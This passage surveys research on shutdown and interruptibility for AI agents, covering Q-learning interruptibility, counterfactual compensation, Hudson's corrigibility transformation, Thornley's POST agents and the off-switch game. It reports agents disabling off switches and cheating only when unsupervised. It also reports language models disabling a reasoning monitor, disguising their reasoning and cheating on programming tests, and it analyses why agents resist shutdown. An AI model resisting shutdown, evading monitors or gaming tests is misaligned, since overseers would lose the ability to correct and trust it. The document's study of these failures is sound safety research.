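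Their remedy is to make the interruption a temporary change to the agent's behaviour. When an operator gives the signal, the agent follows an interruption policy, such as standing still, as if it had chosen to do so. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, what it learns approaches the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Whether an algorithm has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning keeps a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and after each step it moves that value towards

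r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, γ is a discount on later rewards, and the maximum runs over all the actions available in s′. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, moves the value towards

r + γ × Q(s′, the action the agent actually takes next)

If an operator forces the next action, Sarsa lowers its estimate of the previous state's value to reflect the result. Q-learning calculates that estimate as if the agent will take the best action, so the interruption doesn't change it.

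Orseau and Armstrong prove the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning with a two-state example. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 by staying or 1 by moving to a second state. There it can earn 1 again unless an interruption forces it to take an action worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, always earning 1 is worth 2, and always staying is worth 1.8. If the agent is interrupted in the second state at least half the time, moving there is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay, while Q-learning learns to move. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action sampled from its own policy instead of the forced one.

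These results concern the long run and assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, bounded rewards, suitable learning rates, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. An agent that always obeyed might never explore enough, so the theorems let it ignore some interruptions but require its chance of obeying to rise towards 1. One permitted schedule is 1 − c/log t after t steps, for a constant c between 0 and 1. With c at 1, the agent would still ignore about one order in 14 after a million steps. A smaller c makes it more obedient early on but slows its exploration.

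Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an ideal agent that no computer could run. The agent is a variant of one that Lattimore and Hutter designed to learn any deterministic, computable environment. It explores more often than the original, and its average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks to zero despite the interruptions. The proof does not cover AIXI, Hutter's better-known ideal agent, which Orseau and Armstrong call "not a good candidate" because it may never explore enough to behave optimally. Arbital's *Utility indifference* nevertheless classes standard AIXI as interruptible, on the grounds that it plans as though its future self will always take the best action. That claim about AIXI's planning doesn't establish the convergence that Orseau and Armstrong's definition requires.

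### A compensation of zero

Q-learning is one of the off-policy methods for which Armstrong's general formula gives a payment of zero. That payment is correct only according to the learner's own estimate of value. In the two-state example, moving is really worth at most 1.75 when interruptions are common, so an agent that knew this would need a payment of at least 0.25 to be as well off as it would be without interruptions. The Q-learner needs no payment because it values moving at 2 with or without interruptions.

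Arbital's entry objects that a Q-learner is interruptible in this sense only because it cannot represent being interrupted, and so never learns that interruption is possible. A more general intelligence would probably understand how being switched off affects its goals. The result also doesn't show whether an agent would keep its shutdown mechanism, because Orseau and Armstrong's agents can't modify themselves. The entry adds that press reports treated the paper as a general solution for off-switches, though the entry's writers knew of no such claim by either researcher.

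This is a strong objection to relying on Q-learning for a capable agent. It is weaker against the general approach, since the compensated agent also acts as though nobody will press the button, while knowing that somebody may. But ignoring the button still causes the familiar faults. A Q-learner would sell the customer insurance against its shutdown if the policy paid out only when somebody forced it to stop, because it assumes that it will take a better action instead. It also would not prepare for a stop it should expect. Orseau and Armstrong raise the case of a robot that is switched off at 2 a.m. every night and should leave its work in good order beforehand, and they think this may need a completely different solution.

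*Enter the Matrix* (2017) instead proposes moving the agent into a simulation when somebody presses the button, so that it continues to believe it is acting on the world and earning reward. The simulated reward serves much the same purpose as the bonus in the compensation term. However, a more perceptive agent might notice the switch, and the bonus would then depend on how it valued simulated reward.

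### Trained agents and the off switch

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested interruptibility in a warehouse drawn as a grid. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. The direct route crosses a tile that has a 50 per cent chance of freezing the agent there until the episode ends, after 100 steps. The agent can also take a detour to step on a button that disables the tile. The direct route takes 8 steps and the detour 12, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid. The agent is meant to take the direct route, even though that route is worth 0.5 × 42 − 0.5 × 100 = −29 on average and the detour is worth 38.

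They trained two agents for a million steps each, using 20 random starting points and discarding the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, which learns the value of its own actual behaviour, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts, but only after a small change to the code. When the tile overrode Rainbow's choice to go left, the changed code updated the value of the action the tile imposed. Otherwise the update would have attributed the result to going left.

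This was evidence that the theory carries over to neural networks, but the test used one small grid and no payment. Leike and colleagues warn that such a test can reveal a problem but can't prove there is none. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) has since tested language-model agents in the same set of environments, including the off-switch task.

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns about its own behaviour (on-policy) or about the best possible behaviour (off-policy), but *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this distinction does not explain it. Langlois and Everitt model an environment in which the action carried out may differ from the one the agent chose, and analyse what each algorithm's update rule optimises. Q-learning converges to the best policy for a world without such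 changes. So does "virtual Sarsa", which is on-policy but updates on the action its policy would have chosen. "Empirical Sarsa" updates on the action carried out. When it converges at all, it takes account of future interventions but ignores the current one. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that earn most, take account of both current and future interventions.

Their sharpest test is about oversight. An agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and either way it can work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more. But if the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation and, if the policy cheats there, aborts the real task, at a loss of 3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The table also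 gives results for the off-switch grid and for a smaller version of another of Leike and colleagues' grids, in which the agent can drink whisky for a small reward but then moves erratically.

| Algorithm | Behaviour under oversight | Reward | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | chooses reality, cheats everywhere, gets caught | −3 | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | chooses reality, cheats everywhere, gets caught | −3 | no | yes |
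| Empirical Sarsa | chooses simulation and cheats there | 1 | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | chooses reality, behaves in simulation, cheats in reality | 3 | yes | no |

The same algorithms that leave the off switch alone also drink the whisky, because they ignore every change to their actions, whether it comes from an operator or from damage they have done to themselves. Designers can avoid this if they can specify which changes are part of the environment and which are interventions. Langlois and Everitt suggest deliberately using such blind spots to make agents easier to control. They prefer the two agents that got caught, because their behavior reveals the flaw in the reward to the supervisor.

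### Rewarding the agent as though it had refused

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* is a more recent attempt to train agents with a counterfactual payment, and it covers any change of goal, including shutdown. Hudson first gives the agent a way to refuse updates without penalty. Each action specifies both what the agent does and whether it accepts or refuses an update that arrives meanwhile through a designated channel. Because the agent can refuse without penalty, it has no reason to use resources to block the signal.

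Hudson then makes refusing unattractive. Let Q(a, refuse) be the long-run value, by the original goal, of doing a and refusing any update. The agent's new reward is

reward for a while refusing = Q(a, refuse)

reward for a while accepting = Q(a, refuse) + δ

where δ is a small positive bonus. The agent is also myopic, which means that it maximises only the reward for its current action. It still acts with the future in view, because that reward is a prediction of long-run value.

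In the running example, an agent that refuses shutdown after a press would keep its normal utility of 10. Leaving the button alone and accepting shutdown therefore earns 10 + δ, leaving it alone and refusing earns 10, and disabling it and accepting earns 9 + δ. The agent leaves the button alone and accepts shutdown.

An error in the estimate does less damage here than in the 2015 design. It shifts the rewards for accepting and refusing by the same amount, so accepting always earns δ more than refusing. A wrong estimate could still lead the agent to disable the button, but only if the critic overrated that action by more than 1 relative to leaving the button alone. The formula also doesn't subtract shutdown utility, so the agent can't raise its reward by becoming worse at shutting down.

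Hudson proves that the transformed goal gives the agent no reason to prevent updates through the designated channels. Hudson also proves that, if the agent keeps its goal throughout, no other goal with this property performs better as measured by the original goal. The agent also has no reason to stop operators from overriding an action partway through. The proofs assume that the original goal places no value on the agent keeping it, and the performance results also assume that an action has the same consequences whichever goal the agent holds. Holtman's proof needed a similar assumption.

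The agent must also be able to refuse shutdown without penalty, which may not hold outside the model. If operators would respond to a refusal by cutting the power, the agent has the same reason to disable the button as it had under Fallenstein's formula. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only updates through designated channels, and the agent would be disabling the button to avoid the power cut.

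Two other weaknesses of compensation remain. The agent still sells the customer insurance and still leaves a corroded receiver in place, because it never shuts down in the world where it refuses. Hudson's extension for subagents deducts a penalty, larger than any possible gain, for creating an agent that would resist correction. This could deter the careless build if the programmers counted its control software as such an agent. But the extension requires a known list of the actions that create resistant agents, and it doesn't cover the receiver, which isn't an agent.

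### Learning what refusal is worth

In a trained agent, the critic has to estimate Q(a, refuse). When no update arrives, accepting and refusing have the same consequences, so the critic can learn about one from the other. But the critic still needs some experience of real refusals, and a well-trained agent may stop refusing altogether. Hudson suggests keeping a small chance of refusal during training, so operators would have to tolerate some refusals.

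A critic trained only for accuracy might also steer the agent towards actions whose results are easy to predict, since this would improve its accuracy score. Hudson proposes a zero-sum contest between two critics, so that neither benefits from the choice of action.

To keep the agent from tampering with the critic, Hudson gives the reward after the agent has chosen an action but before the action takes effect. Any tampering then comes too late to change the current reward, and a myopic agent doesn't care about later ones. Hudson proves that this holds even if the agent has wrongly learned to value the reward signal itself. But the agent must have learned myopia correctly. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95, for example, would value a permanent increase of 1 per step in its future rewards at 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Hudson thinks it is reasonable to regard myopia as a network's default but concedes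 that nobody can be certain.

### Hudson's experiments

Hudson's first experiment extends the off-switch grid. On the way to the goal, the agent crosses two tiles that each have a 90 per cent chance of ordering a shutdown, but only one does so through a designated channel. Each tile has a button that disables it. The agent should disable only the undesignated tile and accept a shutdown from the other. Hudson trained 64 agents of each kind and tested them with either or both tiles active. The table covers the tests with only the designated tile active.

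| Training | Accepts shutdown | Disables the designated tile |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.8% | 0% |
| Small reward for accepting | 7.8% | 0% |
| Large reward for accepting | 9.4% | 0% |
| Refusal impossible | 1.6% | 79.7% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 92.2% | 0% |

The tile orders a shutdown only 90 per cent of the time, so the transformed agents accepted practically every order. Agents that couldn't refuse mostly went to the button instead, as Theorem 1 predicts when shutdown pays too little. The large reward did not lead agents to seek shutdown, although Theorem 2 suggests it would. Hudson had expected them to step back onto the tile until it stopped them, but they walked on to the goal. They had probably not learned to maximise their reward, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a more capable agent would respond to overpayment.

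In the second experiment, an agent picks ripe and unripe fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggers an update that makes it pick only ripe fruit from then on. The transformed agents accepted the update in 95 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on how much fruit there was, while standard agents accepted it in about 5 per cent. Agents that couldn't refuse the update avoided supervised fruit. A large reward for accepting worked almost as well as the transformation where fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74 per cent where fruit was scarce.

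These results show that a network can learn a counterfactual payment accurately enough for an agent to accept shutdown in a small grid. The agents had no way to place side bets, neglect their equipment or corrupt the critic, so the experiments did not test those failures.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. The models had to pass programming tests that they could pass only by cheating. Another model monitored their reasoning and would stop them if it detected an intention to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73 per cent of cases on average. In the transformed version, the prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, without actually doing so. They then disabled it in 1 per cent of cases, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 per cent to almost none. They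 cheated as often as before, and the monitor caught nearly all of the cheating.

This test involved no actual payment and no critic to estimate value. The prompt also told the models not to disable the monitor, and Hudson did not test that instruction separately, so the drop may show only that the models follow instructions. Hudson expects that applying the transformation during training would make the behaviour more robust. No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on a compensatory payment for shutdown. No other trained agents with a counterfactual payment are known from 2025 or 2026, though some may exist.

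## Do designs without compensation avoid these failures?

The compensated agent neglects its shutdown mechanism because the payment subtracts shutdown utility, and it bets on futures without a shutdown because the payment takes its bonus from those futures. Removing the payment may not be enough, since any agent that disregards the probability of shutdown might behave similarly. Two designs without a payment help to answer this question. One makes the agent disregard the probability of shutdown, and the other gives it a reason to want its shutdown button pressed whenever its operators have good grounds to press it. Both are tested on whether the agent maintains the shutdown mechanism, whether it accepts bad bets tied to shutdown, and whether its behaviour depends on a definition that people could reasonably dispute.

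### Giving up complete preferences

Thorstad lists six assumptions behind Thornley's First Theorem, by which an agent that prefers what it expects without a press will try to prevent one:

1. The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
2. Its preferences are transitive.
3. It likes a higher chance of the better of two prospects at least as much as a lower one.
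4. It is indifferent to moving probability between prospects it is indifferent between.
5. It plans by working backwards from its later choices.
6. It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.

Utility indifference drops the first assumption. Training an agent to be averse to tampering would drop the last one, but Thornley doubts that training could make this aversion reliable.

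Thornley's solution relies on the fact that the theorem applies only if the agent prefers one of the two prospects to the other. His Second Theorem shows that an agent with complete preferences, which either prefers one of any two prospects or is exactly indifferent between them, will nearly always have such a preference. In the fact-finding example, an agent with complete preferences could be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairings, but one with incomplete preferences can lack a preference in all 36.

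Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a complete course of events up to shutdown, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Preferences here are defined by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Lacking a preference differs from indifference. An agent that was indifferent between two trajectories of different lengths would choose the longer one if it offered one more fact, but a POST agent would still choose at random.

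### Ignoring the probability of each length

This seems to imply that the agent will resist shutdown about half the time. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world never chooses between guaranteed lengths, because it assigns some probability to every length whatever it does. Its options differ only in how likely each length is. He then assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely, just as a customer with no preference between ice cream flavours won't bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks one. It follows that the agent never gives anything up to change the probabilities of different lengths, a property he calls Neutrality.

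Suppose an agent makes 1 paperclip before an early shutdown and 3 before a late one. It can resist by giving up 1 paperclip, which raises the chance of a late shutdown from 0.1 to 0.9. An expected utility maximiser resists, because resisting yields 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 expected paperclips and allowing shutdown yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because resisting leaves it with one paperclip fewer whether shutdown comes early or late.

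Neutrality says nothing about options that are better at one length and worse at another. With some further conditions, including transitivity, Thornley proves a stronger result, Neutrality+. Write u(X | l) for the expected utility of option X given that shutdown comes at length l. The agent then chooses the option with the highest value of

Σ u(X | l)

where the sum runs over all the possible lengths. An expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by P(l | X), the probability of that length under that option. Designers can still give some lengths more weight by changing the scale of their utilities, but the agent's actions can't change those weights.

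With only two lengths, early and late, this is the score that Arbital's *Utility indifference* considers, which gives fixed weights to the press and no-press branches. Thornley adds a derivation of it from a pattern of preferences that designers might be able to train. The agent also doesn't need a false belief about shutdown or an estimate of what it would have earned if it had not been shut down.

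### Maintenance and subagents

Thornley's agents do not act as though shutdown will never come, which he counts as an advantage over Armstrong's and Holtman's designs. In the construction site example, such an agent writes the halting code, as Arbital's agent with fixed weights does, because nothing cancels the loss from a careless build.

This result holds only if the agent has preferences about what the machines do after the signal. An agent that cares only about how much it builds before shutdown would choose the careless build, which is slightly better at every length.

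Even an agent that cares about runaway machines may neglect its receiver. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal. Replacing a corroded receiver then makes an early shutdown more likely and lowers utility by 0.01, and a neutral agent never gives up utility for such a change. Designers could instead define shutdown as the sending of the signal. An order the agent failed to receive would then count as an early shutdown, and the damage the machines did would count against leaving the corroded receiver in place.

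The definition also determines what the agent protects itself from. In one of Thornley's examples, a robot that collects rubbish can cross a busy road immediately, with an even chance of being hit, or wait for a gap. It expects 2 units of utility if it crosses and 3 if it waits, so it waits. Being hit by a car isn't a shutdown, so the robot may give up utility to avoid it. By the same reasoning, it may give up utility to stop operators from cutting its power without sending the signal.

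The agent may also block the signal by accident. Thornley describes an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. He recommends several independent shutdown mechanisms, so that the agent is unlikely to block them all by chance.

He argues that an agent will usually create subagents by copying itself, and that the copies will also be neutral. To make a capable agent that isn't neutral, it would probably have to set up a training process, which would be difficult and which humans would easily notice. This is a reasonable answer for subagents as complex as the agent itself, but it doesn't cover the crane software on the construction site, which isn't a copy of anything and fails to stop because nobody wrote the code to make it stop.

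### Bets at fixed odds

Like Arbital's agent, a Neutrality+ agent counts its losses from a shutdown but bets at the wrong odds. To make it useful, designers would give early shutdown a small weight. If that weight were 0.01, the agent would accept 1 unit to insure the customer against early shutdown for any payout below 99 units, however likely early shutdown really was, whereas the compensated agent would agree to a payout of any size.

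Thornley calls the agent's general attitude to such risks reckless. In his example, an agent can earn $1 for its user by working, with a 1 per cent chance of being shut down early, or $2 by stealing, with a 99 per cent chance of being shut down early. If it is still running afterwards, it earns another $100. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3, but the agent steals because stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down early. He replies that the agent will at least let its operators shut it down and retrain it to care about theft. But they can do this only after the theft, and only for the kinds of recklessness they discover.

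He also objects that Armstrong's and Holtman's agents make long-term investments even when they are almost certain to be shut down first. A Neutrality+ agent can do the same. Suppose it can earn $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. If it gives equal weight to early and later shutdown, the investment scores 0 + 3 = 3 and the immediate dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests even if the chance of an early shutdown is 99 per cent.

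Managing the news also remains a problem, because u(X | l) is a conditional expectation. In Thornley's example, an agent has $2 and a coin is tossed. After one result, the agent will earn nothing more and shut down late. After the other, it could earn another $3, but there is a 0.8 probability that its operators will shut it down first. The agent can build a robot in advance that reduces this probability to 0.2.

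| | Value given early shutdown | Value given late shutdown | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Free robot | 2 | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| Robot costing $1 | 1 | 2.33 | 3.33 |

A late shutdown is better news when the robot is in place, so the agent builds a robot that costs nothing. It would pay up to about 42 cents for one, so it doesn't build a robot that costs $1.

Thornley gives several reasons not to worry. The agent has to commit itself before the coin lands, because afterwards it would no longer spend anything to resist. Operators can make such commitments expensive. The agent also won't pay to keep them secret. If a covert robot costs 40 cents and an obvious one costs 20 cents, it builds the obvious one, even if this makes an immediate shutdown 99 per cent likely. If secrecy is free, he expects the agent to commit to shutting itself down after all but the very best news.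 That would be fairly safe, but the agent with the lottery ticket behaves the same way, and an agent that switches itself off after ordinary news is of little use.

An agent may resist even without a prior commitment, if surviving an attempt to resist would be evidence of its power. Suppose in the paperclip example it expects to make 10 paperclips if it resists and survives. Resisting then scores 0 + 10, compared with 1 + 3 for allowing shutdown. Thornley argues that surviving a feeble attempt would be even better evidence. If the agent expects to make 11 paperclips after surviving a feeble attempt, it makes the feeble attempt, which raises its chance of a late shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

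### Training agents to choose lengths at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function for training POST agents, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). An agent plays the same small grid many times, collecting coins, and can step on a button that delays its shutdown. The reward for a coin of value c in run i is

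λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected at that length. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run four times in a row earns 0.81 times the basic reward for choosing it again and 1.23 times for the short one. It can't remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing at random.

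Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policies for this reward choose each length equally often and collect as much as possible at each. They trained simple agents in nine grids, one at a time, and the agents learned to do both with little extra training.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether this carries over to unfamiliar grids. They trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps on 976 grids, and tested them on 200 others. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of such choices and tested it on 1,000. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available at the length it chose. Neutrality measures how random the choice of length is, and equals 1 for an even split between two lengths.

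| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.747 |
| A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.966 |

The DReST networks were more useful in the new grids, although the ordinary ones did better in training. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice reduces overfitting.

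Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness hides a loss. Suppose a coin worth 2 is within reach, and the agent can reach a coin worth 4 only if it presses the delay button. An ordinary agent collects 4, while a neutral one averages 3. If the second coin is worth 100, the ordinary agent collects 100 and the neutral one averages 51. Outside training, the agent would not be choosing at random between guaranteed lengths of time, but it would still pass up a legitimate way to gain more time, even if that required only a small sacrifice. Operators who want an agent that never sacrifices anything to delay its shutdown have to accept some loss of this kind.

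The test closest to real shutdown gives weaker support. In 100 written scenarios, a language model could earn more by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. Models with ordinary training did so 91 per cent of the time, and DReST models 47 per cent. The lower rate is roughly what a model would produce if it treated resistance and compliance as leading to different trajectory lengths and chose between them at random. Thornley's theory predicts that a competent agent will stop choosing at random once it sees both options as gambles over the same lengths. As of April 2026, Cullen and colleagues had not yet tested whether trained agents satisfy Neutrality+.

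### An agent that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) keeps the agent's preferences complete and changes what the agent learns from the off switch being pressed. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The robot aims only to maximise the human's utility, but it does not know U. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

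Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A rational human who knows U allows only the good action, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone, even though it thinks that the action is probably good. In general, its gain from waiting is

Δ = E[U if allowed, otherwise 0] − max(E[U], 0)

With a rational human who knows U, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative (Theorem 1). The robot loses nothing by waiting, and it learns about U from the human's decision. If presses were random, as when lightning causes them, waiting would never be better than the best alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare that case to the indifference found by Soares and colleagues.

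Unlike the compensated agent under either repair, this robot has a reason to care whether a request comes when it should. It also has a reason to maintain its shutdown mechanism. In the example, a working switch is worth 8 − 4 = 4 units, so the robot would give up to 4 units to repair a broken one. It would want its subagents to be stoppable for the same reason. It refuses to insure the customer on bad terms because it uses the real probability of a press and counts the human's losses. It gains nothing from the arm that presses the button after an unlucky coin toss, because the arm doesn't make the human any better off.

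### When deference stops paying

These advantages depend on the robot's uncertainty and the human's judgment. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below one third. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, the limit falls to about 2 per cent. A robot that is certain defers only to a human who never errs (Corollary 1), and even then gains nothing. A robot that keeps learning will therefore have less and less reason to maintain the switch.

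Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard some of this as desirable. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't give the child an off switch. Their model of human error is milder than a constant e, because it makes mistakes rarer when more is at stake. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a related result by Milli and colleagues that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their inferred preferences can serve them better than one that obeys. But such a robot also has a reason to disobey when it has inferred those preferences wrongly, which is the case some operators fear.

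Private information can have the same effect. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues showing that even an aligned agent may resist shutdown if it knows something the human does not. For example, a robot may know that a crane movement worth 10 is safe, while the human, who can't see the load, would stop it half the time. Waiting for the human's decision is then worth 5 on average, while acting at once is worth 10. The more a system knows that its operators don't, the more often this will happen. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* starts from Garber's version of the game but secures obedience with a fixed set of utilities instead of relying on the robot's uncertainty.

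*Corrigibility Transformation* raises the most basic objection, that the result applies only to an agent already trying to maximise a human's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. Designers now have to define what a human wants and how a press reveals it, rather than what would have happened without a press. Carey's example shows that a programming mistake here, such as a sign error in the reward function, can remove the incentive to obey. Similarly, the agent that drugs people to maximise their satisfaction will treat an operator's attempt to stop it as a mistake if its programmers have programmed it to be certain that satisfaction is all people want.
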